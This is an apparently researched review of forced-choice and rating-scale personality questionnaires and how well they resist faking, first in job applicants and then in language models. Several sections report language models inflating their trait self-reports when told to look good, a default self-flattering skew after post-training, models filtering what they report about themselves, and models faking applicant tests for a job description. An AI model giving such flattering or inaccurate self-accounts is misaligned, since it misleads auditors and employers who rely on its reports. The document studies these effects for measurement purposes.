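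All of these respondents gave plain rankings. For graded pairs, the format Okada and colleagues used, Lingel and colleagues found reliable and nearly normative scores when half of the pairs had mixed keys. With 20% mixed pairs, or with same-key pairs that had not been optimised further, reliability was lower and the scores showed signs of ipsativity. Same-key pairs did well when an algorithm chose them for a good combination of loadings. This agrees with the formula above, in which a pair with loadings of 0.5 and 1.5 gives much more information about the overall level than a pair with loadings of 1.0 and 1.2. Okada and colleagues' program constrained the keys but not the loadings.

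### Whether the overall level is worth measuring

Matched pairs are designed to cancel a uniform shift. If a respondent exaggerates every virtue equally, the pairs remove the exaggeration but preserve the order in which the virtues fit the respondent. That order is enough to answer a question such as whether a model playing a character is more conscientious than agreeable.

But the same arithmetic makes a respondent who really is high on every desirable trait look average. Suppose a developer succeeds in training a new version of a model to be more considerate, diligent and even-tempered. Its self-ratings would rise, but they could also rise if the model were only describing itself too favorably. Matched pairs would show almost no change, so an auditor comparing the two versions could conclude that the training had done nothing.

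Researchers have long disagreed about which of these descriptions fits people better. Bäckström and Björklund distinguish three ways to understand socially desirable responding. It may reflect a general factor of personality that influences all of the Big Five, a separate sixth trait such as a tendency to manage impressions, or only a style of answering questionnaires, with no counterpart outside them. Cancelling it improves the measurement if it is a style, but removes part of the personality being measured if it is a general factor.

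An example with two students shows how matched blocks can miss a difference on every trait at once. Jill is both conscientious and extraverted, and Jack is neither. Asked to choose between organising schoolbooks and meeting friends, neither has a clear preference, so the choice reveals nothing about them. Asked to choose between taking on a challenge and a quiet evening at home, Jill takes the challenge and Jack stays in. Given the choice of skipping homework or going to an exciting club, Jill goes to the club and Jack skips his homework. Only the last two questions distinguish Jill from Jack, because each pairs the desirable end of one trait with the undesirable end of the other.

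Their simulation built forced-choice answers from the real ratings of 831 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 3,229 people on a 120-item one. It drew three statements at a time from different traits and assumed each person would choose the statement they had rated highest and reject the one they had rated lowest. For the mixed versions, it reversed some of the ratings at random, as if the questionnaire had contained the opposite statement. With many blocks and mixed keys, simple counts of the choices carried the same information as the ratings, including people's tendency to flatter themselves.

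This result supports the cancellation argument more than it contradicts it. Mixed keys restore the overall level, along with any exaggeration in the ratings. The simulation can't show whether real respondents flatter themselves less in matched blocks, because its respondents never made a choice. Their flattery was already in the ratings, and reversing a number doesn't create a statement that sounds as bad as "Shirk my duties". The neutrally worded statements that Bäckström and Björklund prefer would let a designer mix keys without making the better answer obvious. They would fill the gap between 4.98 and 6.45 left by Okada and colleagues' selection.

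### Mixed keys against close matching in a real test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, tested the trade-off on people. (This is a different team from the one that compared formats on language models.) They built four questionnaires from the same 60 statements about six traits, each with 20 blocks of three. The questionnaires differed in how closely they matched the statements in each block on desirability and in how many blocks had mixed keys. More than 2,100 people answered honestly, first on one of the four versions and then with ratings. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job.

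| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-key blocks out of 20 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 12 | – |
| Average desirability gap in a block (1–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 1.09 | – |
| Correlation with rating scores, honest answers | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | – |
| Average rise in scores when faking, in standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

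(The correlations and score rises are corrected for unreliability.)

Version 1, with the closest matching, was the hardest to fake and agreed least with the ratings. Version 4 was easier to fake than the ratings. The researchers suggest that a good statement next to a bad one makes the better answer more obvious than either statement does alone. Version 2 recovered most of the lost agreement with only three more mixed blocks. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend mixing keys in up to 30% of the blocks, and they reject Bürkner and colleagues' conclusion that the two aims are incompatible.

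The usual reliability statistic would not have revealed the problem, because it averaged between 0.69 and 0.73 for all four versions under honest instructions. The damage in version 1 appeared in the relationships between traits. Emotionality and honesty-humility, two of the six traits, correlated at 0.06 in the ratings and 0.36 in version 1.

However, agreement with ratings is a questionable standard because people also flatter themselves in ratings. The researchers therefore tested how well the scores predicted other things about the participants. For outcomes that people reported on rating scales, such as misbehaviour at work, the ratings explained 24% of the variance on average and version 1 explained only 14%. For more objective facts, such as education and wages, the ratings explained 8.5% and version 1 explained 7.2%, while versions 3 and 4 did slightly better than the ratings. Part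 of what close matching removes is therefore probably a habit of answering rating scales that affects both the trait ratings and the self-reported outcomes. The differences on the objective facts are too small to show whether it also removes real information about traits.

The 30% rule is hard to apply to Okada and colleagues' questionnaire because 40% of its pairs have mixed keys by the ordinary definition, but none do by the definition that matters for a uniform shift. The questionnaire is more closely matched than version 1 and provides less information about the overall level, so the comparison suggests that it is highly resistant to faking but that there is a real risk its scores lose the level entirely.

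### A simulation that would settle the question

Okada and colleagues published their data and code, so a researcher could measure the size of the problem by simulation, without asking a language model any more questions. The researcher would use the scoring model, with the loadings and thresholds estimated from the nine models for the 30 pairs, to generate honest answers for the 50 personas. To simulate the fake-good condition, the researcher would raise each persona's agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness by a fixed amount, lower its neuroticism by the same amount, and generate a second set of answers. Scoring both sets together, as the study did, and repeating this for shifts of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations would show the effect size that the questionnaire produces for each known shift.

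If a true rise of one or two standard deviations is measured as an effect below 0.2, small effects in the real data can't distinguish a model that held to its persona from one that improved equally on every trait. If the measured effect grows with the true one, small effects do suggest that the model held to its persona. A second run should shift each trait as far as it moved in the same model's ratings, because the matched pairs would have had to suppress those uneven shifts to produce the small effects.

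A quicker check uses the answers already collected under honest instructions. It correlates each persona's known average across the five desirable traits with the average of its estimated scores. If the correlation across the 50 personas is strong, the questionnaire does register the overall level, and much of the argument in this section loses its force. If the correlation is close to zero while recovery of the separate traits is near 0.7, the scores show how a persona's traits compare with one another but give little information about their overall level.

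## How far forced choice reduces faking in people

The reputation of forced-choice questionnaires comes from studies of job applicants and of people pretending to be job applicants. Researchers either ask the same people to answer twice, once honestly and once to impress an employer, or compare applicants with people who have nothing to gain. They measure inflation as the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. An inflation of 0.5 means that faking raises the average person's score to about the 69th percentile of honest respondents.

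Individual studies disagree about how much forced choice reduces faking. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado describe an experiment by Christiansen, Burns and Montgomery (2005) in which faking inflated scores by 0.26 with forced choice and 0.96 with ratings. The gap was much smaller in a 2002 study by Bowen, Martin and Hunt, at 0.24 for forced choice and 0.41 for ratings, and Heggestad and colleagues found in 2006 that people could fake both formats to a similar degree. Researchers have tried to resolve this disagreement with three meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies into one estimate.

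### Three meta-analyses

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) gives the most favourable estimate. It pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores when little was at stake with scores in simulated or real hiring, and found a negligible average inflation of 0.06. Scores rose less when the statements were balanced on desirability and when the scoring was normative.

One very large study probably pulled this average down. It tested more than 120,000 people with the TAPAS, an adaptive personality test, and its supposedly honest group took the test alongside measures that counted in a real selection process. Martínez and Salgado relay a 2020 criticism by Trent and colleagues that nobody had told this group the personality test was only for research. If these people also tried to look good, both groups in the comparison were faking.

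Averaging over traits also hides faking. Applicants don't need to exaggerate every trait, and when the scorer counts choices, gaining a point on one trait means losing a point on another. In experiments where the same people answered a fully ipsative questionnaire twice, conscientiousness rose by 1.08 standard deviations and extraversion by 0.87, while agreeableness fell by 0.49. The average over the five traits was 0.38, about a third of the rise in conscientiousness.

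Martínez and Salgado therefore reported each of the Big Five separately. They pooled 82 samples with 106,266 people and left out studies whose honest group might not have answered sincerely. They also separated fully ipsative questionnaires from quasi-ipsative ones, in which the scores don't add up to a constant, for example because respondents rank only some of the statements in a block. The table shows score inflation among real applicants. The figures for rating scales are averages of two earlier meta-analyses.

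| Trait | Rating scales | Forced choice, ipsative | Forced choice, quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |

For four traits, scores on the quasi-ipsative questionnaires showed little inflation or fell. But scores for conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts job performance, were inflated about as much as on rating scales.

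Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative questionnaires resist faking best, but their figures for conscientiousness support this only in experiments where the same people gave both the honest and the faked answers. In those experiments, faking inflated scores by 1.08 on ipsative questionnaires, a figure based on 366 people, and by 0.41 on quasi-ipsative ones. When different people gave the honest and the faked answers, inflation was lower on the ipsative questionnaires, at 0.18 against 0.53, and it was also lower on them among applicants.

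They also suggest that faking is partly a laboratory phenomenon, since real applicants inflate their scores less than people told to fake. Martínez, Salgado and Lado (2022), in *Quasi-ipsative Forced-Choice Personality Inventories and the Control of Faking*, add that experiments overstate the effect. They attribute 0.12 of the average observed inflation of 0.21 to transient error, meaning differences between two sittings that the instruction to fake didn't cause, and only 0.09 to faking.

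The applicant figures have problems too. When a study had no honest group, Martínez and Salgado compared its participants with the test's published norms, but applicants may differ from a norm group for reasons other than faking. A few very large samples also dominate some averages. The quasi-ipsative figure for agreeableness comes from five samples totaling 87,627 people, so at least one had more than 17,000.

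The effects vary widely between studies. For conscientiousness on quasi-ipsative questionnaires, again with the same people answering twice, Martínez and Salgado estimate an average inflation of 0.49 standard deviations after correcting for random error in the scores. The corrected effects have a standard deviation of 0.52 across studies. If they follow a normal distribution, scores would be inflated by more than one standard deviation in about one study in six. An employer or researcher can't assume that a given questionnaire will perform like the average one.

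In both of these meta-analyses, the figures for rating scales come from different people and different tests than the figures for forced choice. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) makes the fairest comparison because it included only studies that tested comparable versions of a questionnaire in both formats.

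| | Forced choice | Rating scales | Share of the inflation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.41 | 0.75 | 45% |
| Traits that the situation makes desirable | 0.61 | 0.99 | 38% |

Faking raises an average person's score on job-relevant traits to about the 84th percentile with ratings and about the 73rd with forced choice. Borman et al. (2023), citing Cao and Drasgow and a 2021 study by Wetzel, Frick and Brown, similarly write that well-designed forced-choice measures "appear to exhibit lower rates and extents of faking".

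Experiments show more clearly than pooled averages how much of the benefit depends on desirability matching, because the pooled questionnaires differ in many ways at once. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment on mixed keys and close matching, only the most loosely matched version was easier to fake than ratings.

### What applicants can still work out

Forced choice helps least on the traits applicants have the strongest reason to fake. Cao and Drasgow found more inflation on traits relevant to the target job than on other traits, and Speer and colleagues' figures follow the same pattern.

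In a single experiment for his doctorate, Cao (2016, *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*) asked 1,559 people to complete questionnaires about their vocational interests as if they were applying for a particular job. They consistently exaggerated the interest that matched the job. Compared with rating scales, forced choice reduced inflation of the other interests, but it did not reduce inflation of the matching interest.

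This is probably because designers match statements on how good they sound in general, while an applicant thinks about one job. Hughes and colleagues found that desirability differs between jobs even in closely matched blocks, which fits this explanation.

A designer could instead match the statements for a particular job, using ratings from people who know it. This would make the pairs harder to fake, but the designer would need new ratings and probably new pairs for every job. Closely matched pairs also barely measure a respondent's overall level, as the previous section explained.

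Faking takes more thought in a matched block than on a rating scale, because the applicant has to compare two attractive statements, guess which one the employer values more, and keep to that guess through the rest of the questionnaire. In 2006, Vasilopoulos and colleagues found that when people faked, their forced-choice scores were related to their cognitive ability.

If more able applicants are better at faking matched blocks, the scores partly measure reasoning, and the format limits faking more in some respondents than in others. Average results may then be a poor guide to how well it would limit faking by an unusually capable respondent, including a language model that understands well what employers look for.

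### Lower inflation and more accurate scores

People often treat lower inflation as proof that the scores are more accurate. Inflation only describes the average, though, and an employer choosing between applicants needs their order. Suppose that everyone exaggerates their conscientiousness by one standard deviation in one format. In another format, half of the applicants exaggerate by 0.6 and the other half answer honestly. (The numbers are invented, and honest scores are assumed to be correct and normally distributed.)

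| | Everyone exaggerates by 1.0 | Half exaggerate by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Employer hires the top 10%: share of hires who would have missed out on honest scores | 0% | 25% |
| Employer accepts everyone above the score that 10% reach honestly: share accepted | 39% | 17% |

With the first format, an employer who hires the top 10% picks exactly the right people, even though the average inflation is more than three times as large. With the second, applicants who exaggerated take three quarters of the places. But if the employer uses a fixed pass mark, the second format is much better, because far fewer people pass by exaggerating. Lower inflation also helps anyone who wants to know a group's average score.

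Speer and colleagues' correlations suggest that faking changes how people rank on forced-choice questionnaires. Forced-choice scores correlated with rating scores at .73 when people answered both honestly, but at .59 when they faked the forced-choice version. If everyone had exaggerated by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed the same, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The variance shared by the two formats fell by about a third, from 53% to 35%. This comparison is rough because the two correlations may come from partly different studies.

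Forced-choice scores are still more accurate than ratings if they better predict something outside the questionnaire. A meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues found that both formats predicted outcomes such as job performance about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite this meta-analysis, among others, for the claim that forced-choice scores have higher predictive validity, but it supports that claim only for faked answers.

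Cao's experiment is less encouraging. When participants exaggerated the interest that matched the job, the fit between their interests and the job became a worse predictor of outcomes. Forced choice reduced the inflation of some scores but didn't reduce this loss of prediction. Speer and colleagues' result should count for more, because it comes from a meta-analysis, while Cao's comes from one experiment on interests instead of personality.

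A forced-choice questionnaire can predict job performance better without measuring the trait better. Cognitive ability helps people do most jobs well, so if able applicants are better at faking matched blocks, their higher conscientiousness scores could predict good performance even if they are no more conscientious than anyone else. An employer might be content with those scores, but they would mislead a researcher who wants to measure conscientiousness.

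Studies also disagree about whether model-based scores predict outcomes better than simple counts. Martínez and Salgado report that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found a slight advantage for model-based scores, averaging 0.09, but that two later teams got better predictions from counts: Lee and colleagues (2018) and Fisher and colleagues (2019), who pooled results from 611 people. Both later teams used a quasi-ipsative questionnaire, so their results don't show that fully ipsative counts predict well, but they do weaken the assumption that model-based scores always predict better.

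### Correcting ratings instead of replacing them

Researchers can also keep the rating scale and use a statistical model to remove the flattery afterwards. Kreitchmann et al. (2019) compared this approach with forced choice. Psychology students in Madrid rated 60 Big Five statements and also chose between the same statements in 30 pairs, and 558 students gave usable answers. Nobody told them to fake, so the study concerns the flattery in everyday self-descriptions.

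The researchers added four statements designed to detect flattering answers. Their model treated each rating as a mixture of the trait and the respondent's tendencies to flatter themselves and to agree with everything. After dropping statements that didn't measure their trait cleanly, they had 40 left, or 20 pairs. They calculated reliability from half of the students, 85 of whom also reported their grades in the Spanish university entrance exam.

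| | Plain ratings | Corrected ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | | | |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .46 | .49 |
| Conscientiousness | .92 | .83 | .50 |
| Emotional stability | .78 | .70 | .66 |
| Extraversion | .78 | .75 | .60 |
| Openness | .89 | .67 | .65 |
| **Correlation with the four flattery statements** | | | |
| Agreeableness | .40 | .05 | .26 |
| **Correlation with exam grades** | | | |
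| Conscientiousness | .01 | −.01 | .12 |
| Openness | .31 | .35 | .13 |

Forced choice was the least reliable format on four of the five traits, as one would expect from 20 plain choices against 40 graded ratings. It weakened the link between agreeableness and flattery, though some of the apparent reduction comes from its lower reliability. After adjusting for reliability, the correlation was .44 for forced choice and .60 for plain ratings.

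Statistical correction removed nearly all of the link, but it seems to have removed much of the trait too. The average loading of the six positively keyed agreeableness statements on agreeableness fell from .42 in the plain ratings to .15 after the correction. The ratings' correlation with forced-choice scores for the same trait fell from .89 to .53 (both adjusted for unreliability). Kreitchmann et al. suspect that the four flattery statements partly measure agreeableness, which would make the model count considerateness as self-flattery. Forced choice avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate measure of flattery.

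The exam grades don't show which approach is better. Earlier meta-analyses found a correlation of about .20 between conscientiousness and university grades, and forced choice came closest to it. But with 85 students, a correlation of .12 has an uncertainty range of about −.10 to .32, so the true value could be zero. Corrected ratings did better than forced choice on openness.

Kreitchmann et al. attribute the uneven results to differences within the pairs. In pairs with a conscientiousness statement, the two statements had similar loadings on flattery, differing by 0.13 on average. The average difference was 0.33 for pairs with an openness statement and 0.41 for pairs with an agreeableness statement. Their program chose pairs to estimate traits precisely and did not match the statements on desirability, so the study probably understates how well a closely matched questionnaire would control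 flattery.

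## Whether matched formats reduce skew in language models' trait reports

Okada and colleagues adapted an experiment from psychology in which the same respondent answers once honestly and once to make a good impression. When trying to make a good impression, all nine language models shifted towards the profile of a likeable person on rating scales, but they shifted much less on desirability-matched pairs. However, the models were playing invented people and had been explicitly told to look good. Auditors usually want to know whether a model presents itself too favourably without being told to, and there is much less evidence about that.

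### Nine models playing 50 invented people

Okada and colleagues tested a large, a medium and a small model from each of three companies: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. They collected the answers on 24 and 25 December 2025 using each company's default settings.

To create a persona, the researchers drew five trait scores and converted each to a stanine, a nine-step scale whose steps are mostly half a standard deviation wide. A conscientiousness score of 1.5, for example, falls on the eighth step. They then wrote one sentence per trait, with adjectives that suited the step and intensity words such as "extremely", "very" or "a bit". The steps correlate with the original scores at about 0.98, so a respondent that followed its description exactly could reach a recovery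 close to 1.

Every model played all 50 personas under both instructions and in both formats, giving 9,000 answers per model and 81,000 in all. Both formats used the same 60 statements, so the choice of statements can't explain a difference between ratings and pairs.

### How the effect size works

Okada and colleagues' effect size is the average change in a trait score between the honest and fake-good conditions, $\bar\Delta$, divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

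$$d_z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{SD_\Delta}$$

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a move in the desirable direction. Here is how it works with invented changes for five personas:

| | Change in each persona's conscientiousness score | Average | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.9, 1.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Matched pairs | 0.3, −0.4, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

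The denominator is the spread of the changes, so the effect size depends on how consistent the changes are as well as how large they are. If every persona's score rose by between 0.05 and 0.15, the changes would be tiny but the effect size would be about 2 or more.

The human figures given earlier divide by the spread of the scores themselves. If the scores vary equally under both instructions and correlate with each other at $\rho$, the two measures are related by

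$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The two effect sizes are equal when $\rho$ is .5, but when it is .9, $d_z$ is more than twice as large. The inflation of 0.75 that Speer and colleagues found for people's ratings would then become about 1.7. Okada and colleagues compare their results with that meta-analysis and call the rating shifts of models and people comparable, but they warn that the human studies used many different questionnaires. The comparison is also rough because the effect sizes may have different denominators.

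### Large shifts on ratings, small ones on matched pairs

Measuring nine models on five traits gave 45 shifts. On ratings, all 45 were in the desirable direction and consistently large. On matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though some models still had a shift too large to ignore.

Okada and colleagues also summarised each model's shift across the five traits as an effect size. They treat values up to 0.2 as negligible, values up to 0.5 as a reason for caution, and larger values as a reason to avoid the format. With ratings, most models had effect sizes above 0.5. Matched pairs lowered the effect size for every model, typically to 0.5 or below.

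An estimate from 50 personas is also imprecise. For a single trait, the margin of error around an effect size near zero is about ±0.28, so a model with a measured shift of 0.1 could have a true shift of almost 0.4, well above the limit for a negligible effect.

Having fewer answers explains little of the drop. Halving the number of answers increases the random error in a score by roughly 40%, which would reduce an effect size of 1.0 to about 0.7. The paired format itself is a much more likely cause, because a rise on every trait at once mostly cancels out within the pairs.

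The study also can't show how much of the drop comes from the matching, because Okada and colleagues compared ratings with matched forced-choice pairs but not with randomly chosen ones. In the experiment on people by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the most loosely matched version was easier to fake than ratings, which suggests that matching matters a great deal. Testing models on randomly chosen pairs as well would show whether the same is true of them.

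Okada and colleagues point out that the reduction was greatest for the models with the largest rating shifts. This is almost inevitable, because if every model ends up near zero, the one that started highest drops the most. Model size did not reliably predict how much a model shifted. Some of the more capable models shifted less on matched pairs, but others kept a measurable shift in both formats.

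All three companies have since released newer models, but as of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published the same comparison for any of them. Salecha and colleagues found that larger and newer models shifted more on ratings, so the December 2025 results may not apply to these models. The prompts, statements and code are public, so the comparison would be easy to repeat.

### The cost in recovery

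For most models, recovery (the correlation between the estimated trait scores and the personas' true scores) was lower on matched pairs than on ratings. On matched pairs it was still mostly .50 or above. Okada and colleagues call values from .50 to .70 acceptable and higher values strong.

These labels make the questionnaires sound more accurate than they are for comparing individual respondents. If the scores are normally distributed, a questionnaire with a recovery of .50 correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen personas has more of a trait 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a recovery of .70 and 86% for .90. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

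Okada and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from having 30 answers instead of 60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a recovery of .60 with 30 pairs would rise to about .73 with 60 equally good pairs. The gain would be smaller if the pairs don't measure the overall level of the traits, because more pairs of the same kind wouldn't measure it either.

The recovery figures weighed against the shifts come from the honest condition, but an auditor would care more about recovery when the model is trying to impress. On a rating scale, a model told to look good could give nearly the same perfect answers for a careless persona as for a diligent one, which would destroy the differences that recovery depends on. If matched pairs kept a recovery of .60 in that condition while ratings fell well below it, the lower recovery of matched pairs under honest instructions would be worth accepting.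 The existing data allow this comparison, since every model answered both formats under both instructions.

Even perfect recovery of the persona's traits would only show that a model can answer in line with a description it was given. The prompt states the traits in adjectives, and the questionnaire describes the same traits in short phrases. A model told that it is very organised doesn't need self-knowledge to decide that "Make plans and stick to them" fits.

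### Instructed skew and default skew

The effect size measures instructed skew, the extra flattery that appears when a prompt asks for a good impression. Default skew is the flattery that is there anyway. Suppose that a persona's true score is $\theta$, the default skew is $b$, and the fake-good instruction adds $f$. The difference between the two conditions is

$$(\theta + b + f) - (\theta + b) = f,$$

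so the default skew drops out.

Recovery can't detect a constant skew either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose three personas have true conscientiousness scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a model answers as if they were 0, 1 and 2, whatever the instruction. Its scores don't change when the prompt asks for a good impression, and its recovery is perfect, even though every score is one standard deviation too high.

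Comparing the nine models' ratings under the honesty instruction would reveal some of the default skew. All nine played the same 50 people, so a model that gives higher ratings than the others on desirable traits probably inflates its characters' ratings more. This comparison would miss any skew that all nine models share. Okada and colleagues could also add a condition that mentions neither honesty nor impressions. Most questionnaires that researchers give to models don't include an honesty instruction, and that instruction may already remove some of the skew.

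Studies that compare the same model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, provide good evidence of default skew. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Its before-and-after comparisons suggest that post-training systematically moves scores towards the socially desirable end. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 pairs of open models on a questionnaire about inner life. Post-training raised agreement with statements about warmth, enjoyment and meaning in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

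Plisiecki and colleagues also found that some models avoid claims about themselves that they readily make when playing someone else. Among 41 models, the quarter least willing to report distress agreed with the distress statements at an average of .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when playing a typical person. For the quarter most willing to report distress, the average rose only from .54 to .58. The researchers compare this restraint to socially desirable responding, except that the people who prepared the training data manage the impression on the model's behalf.

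This weakens the case for generalising from personas. Okada and colleagues' models always answered as people, and the restraint mostly disappears in that role. A model could therefore do well in their study and still heavily filter what it reports about itself.

Matched pairs should in principle cancel a default skew that raises every desirable trait equally, but they would also remove real differences between models that have the same effect. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits correlated at .92 or higher, and that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If models differ mainly in how high they score on everything, matching removes most of these already small differences.

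### Six models answering as an AI

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring default self-description. They asked six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, how similar each statement was to their nature as an AI, without telling them to fake their answers. The two formats gave the same broad profile but differed in detail.

| Trait | Ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | High, just ahead of agreeableness | High, clearly ahead of agreeableness in most models |
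| Agreeableness | High | High |
| Openness | Moderate | Moderate |
| Extraversion | Low to moderate | Much lower |
| Neuroticism | Low | Low |

A ranking exaggerates small preferences, so the gap between conscientiousness and agreeableness may not reflect greater precision. Suppose a model very slightly favors conscientiousness statements over agreeableness statements. It could give both a 6 on a rating scale, but in a ranking it would place the conscientiousness statement higher nearly every time the two were compared, especially at temperature zero.

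Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than ratings do, but one of their examples fits this poorly. GPT-3.5 differed from the other models on ratings but had a similar forced-choice profile. Li and colleagues attribute the difference on ratings to measurement error in the rating prompt. This is plausible, but forced choice could also have hidden a real difference in overall level.

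The ratings did contain a good deal of another kind of error. Li and colleagues reverse-scored the negatively keyed statements, then compared each model's average on them with its average on the positively keyed ones. A respondent with a consistent profile should get similar averages. The study's consistency index implies a typical gap of about 1.0 point for GLM-4 9B, 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and between 1.6 and 2.3 points for the other four models, out of a possible 6.

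Such gaps come from agreeing with every statement or rejecting every statement, not from flattery. A model might reject them all because they describe a person. Ranking the statements prevents both habits, since only one can come first. So some of the improvement that Li and colleagues credit to forced choice probably has nothing to do with desirability.

Li and colleagues also ran the forced-choice test in six languages on the four models they accessed through an online service. GPT-4o's profile varied least across languages and GPT-3.5's most. Extraversion was lower in Spanish than in the other languages, and neuroticism was lower in Chinese. Openness was lower in French for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues suggest that the models picked up cultural differences, and point out that studies of people also find lower neuroticism in Chinese samples. The differences could also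 come from mismatched blocks, because the researchers matched the statements using ratings of the English wording, and a translated statement can sound more or less flattering than the original.

### Flattery, temperament or statements that don't apply

The forced-choice profile was still socially desirable, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Some of this could be remaining desirability bias, because the statements in a block could differ by up to two points in desirability. But extraversion is also desirable in a person, and the models scored very low on it. A respondent who only wanted to impress would have little reason to rank extraversion so low, although the scoring lowers some trait whenever it raises others.

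The models could also be describing themselves accurately. Developers train assistants to follow instructions carefully, treat users considerately and stay even-tempered under provocation, so an average conscientiousness score for such a model would need more explanation than a high one. On this view, a good measure should preserve a flattering profile when it is true, and a profile's persistence under forced choice is evidence that it is accurate.

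However, a model could produce these results without flattery or temperament. Li and colleagues' prompt asked about the model's nature as an AI. Language models finish tasks, but making friends and getting stressed presuppose a social life and a nervous system. A model that ranked the statements only by whether they could be true of software would score high on conscientiousness and low on extraversion and neuroticism. Li and colleagues offer part of this explanation when they say that the low extraversion scores match what language models are really like. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human-written statements did not describe language models appropriately, while versions adapted for models could.

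A researcher could test this with the existing answers by having people rate how far each statement can apply to an AI model, then checking whether applicability or desirability better predicts which statement a model ranks first. The raters would need clear instructions, since the human annotators in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* agreed poorly on which items depend on specifically human circumstances. If applicability mattered more, designers would have to match statements on it as well as on desirability. Adding a fake-good condition to the same blocks would show how much models can still flatter themselves under the two-point limit.

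### Language models as job applicants

Employers worry that applicants will ask a language model to fill in the test. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and the writing tool Jasper two personality tests, one in the rating format, which people find fairly easy to fake, and a forced-choice test, which they find harder. Phillips explained in Canadian HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?* that the researchers gave the models a job description and told them to give the best possible answers. They compared the models with students who had earlier been told to fake.

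Most of the models faked the easier test at least as well as the students but had more trouble with the harder, forced-choice test. GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of the students on the easier test and 91.8% on the forced-choice test. If the students' scores were normally distributed, GPT-4 was about 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the easier test and 1.4 on the forced-choice test, so forced choice cut its lead roughly in half. But the students were also faking, and they too found the forced-choice test harder, so GPT-4's lead doesn't measure how far its scores were from an honest answer.

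The forced-choice format also does not guarantee equally desirable options. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by a test publisher, covers this study and a later one by the same pair, which used blocks of phrases. The review's example pairs a wish to outdo fellow students with a habit of working only as hard as one's own target marks require. Both phrases concern conscientiousness, and most applicants would immediately see which one an employer prefers. According to Hogrefe, the models still found phrase-based tests harder to fake, and they had particular trouble with less commonly discussed traits such as integrity.

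The applicant studies used a more specific kind of faking than Okada and colleagues did. Asking a model to present itself in the best possible light gives it no reason to favour one virtue over another, but a job description does, even between closely matched statements. Twelve of the 30 pairs contain a conscientiousness statement, so a model that knew the job could raise its conscientiousness score at the expense of the other traits. Matched pairs can detect this uneven shift, so a small effect with a job description would be stronger evidence that the format resists faking than a small effect with the general instruction.

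Asking each question separately may also make faking harder. Hogrefe reports that models tailored their answers less precisely when Phillips and Robie reset them before each item, leaving them with only what they had learned in training. Okada and colleagues' published prompt contains one pair at a time. With all 30 pairs in a single prompt, a model could consistently promote a chosen set of traits.

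Language models may not always fake better than people, despite GPT-4's success in 2023. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with people who were also trying to look ideal for a job. According to Hogrefe, ChatGPT could raise its scores on job-relevant traits but did not consistently beat the people.

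### Questionnaire scores and generated text

Even an unskewed questionnaire is of little use if its scores don't match what a model writes. Contreras found an average correlation of .09, across five factors, between models' self-reports and human ratings of their text. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, which covers caution and refusals. Human raters agreed more reliably about guardedness than about any other factor, but their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters placed it slightly above average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40.

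Question format also affected how the models ranked. Contreras wrote direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits, and the two ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. A change of format can therefore change the rankings completely without any faking, so it is risky to treat forced-choice scores as ratings with the faking removed.

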